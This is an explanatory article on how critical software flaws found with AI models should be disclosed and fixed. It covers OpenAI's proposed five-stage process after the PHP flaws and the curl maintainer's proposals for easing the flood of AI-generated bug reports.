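In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws that affect many products at once. It grew out of a two-month response to flaws in PHP, the free programming language behind many websites. The security company Calif had found one of them with an OpenAI model, and Wiz had independently found both. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

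1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways round the fix and for related flaws.
2. Affected organisations get early notice. A company that hosts websites, for example, can test a temporary protection.
3. Governments join the response. For PHP these included the White House and CISA.
4. Once the fix and the publication plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
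5. After the fix comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

Maintainers decide which organisations learn of a flaw before the public does. They consider each organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep the flaw secret.

Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports in this way, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent choices about whom to include. OpenAI's plan addresses the inconsistency by applying the same criteria to comparable organisations, but leaks are harder to prevent. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of leaking a report, the risk of a leak would be about 10% with 10 organisations and about 40% with 50.

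That risk may be worth taking for a flaw in PHP, since a few hosting companies can protect a huge number of websites before attackers learn of the flaw. Taking it makes less sense for the thousands of smaller flaws on Anthropic's list. OpenAI hasn't decided how long the secret period should last and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for advice. Wiz found the same flaws independently, and an attacker could have too, which is a good reason to keep the period short.

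### Reducing the burden

The simplest remedy is to require proof. Stenberg asks for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, and for an opening paragraph written by a person. If reporters can't explain the problem in a few sentences, he says, they don't understand it well enough to report it. Requiring a reproducer filters out invented flaws, but it no longer limits the number of reports much, because AI can now write a reproducer in "a prompt or two". The requirement also works badly for prompt injections that succeed only occasionally.

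A reporter can save maintainers more time by also supplying a fix and a test. Some of the fixes from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often the developers had to write their own. Developers have to read a supplied fix carefully, because the fix in the mistaken report would have made curl less safe.

In OpenAI's programme Patch the Planet, security engineers check findings before maintainers see them, then help write fixes and tests. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security company that works on the programme, reports hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. One Trail of Bits engineer's week on curl produced 22 issues, one of which curl was treating as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Curl still had work to do, but that many issues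 are easier to handle when they come from one engineer who can answer questions than when they come from strangers.

Stenberg rejects proposals to charge a deposit for each report because international payments and refunds would create more work, and the charge would put off some people with real findings. He is more interested in limits based on a reporter's record or account age. But most of curl's reports come from people reporting to it for the first time, so strict limits would also block good newcomers. A company could instead limit how many unresolved reports a newcomer may have at once, with an exception for anything that looks critical.

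All these measures reduce the number of reports or the work each one takes, but somebody still has to judge those that remain. Stenberg would like companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project could employ more developers. When curl announced its July break, it promised to keep helping paying customers, but no new company signed up. AI developers have a particular reason to contribute because they are sending maintainers thousands of reports. Companies that pay for models to find flaws and for outside firms to confirm them could also pay maintainers to fix them.
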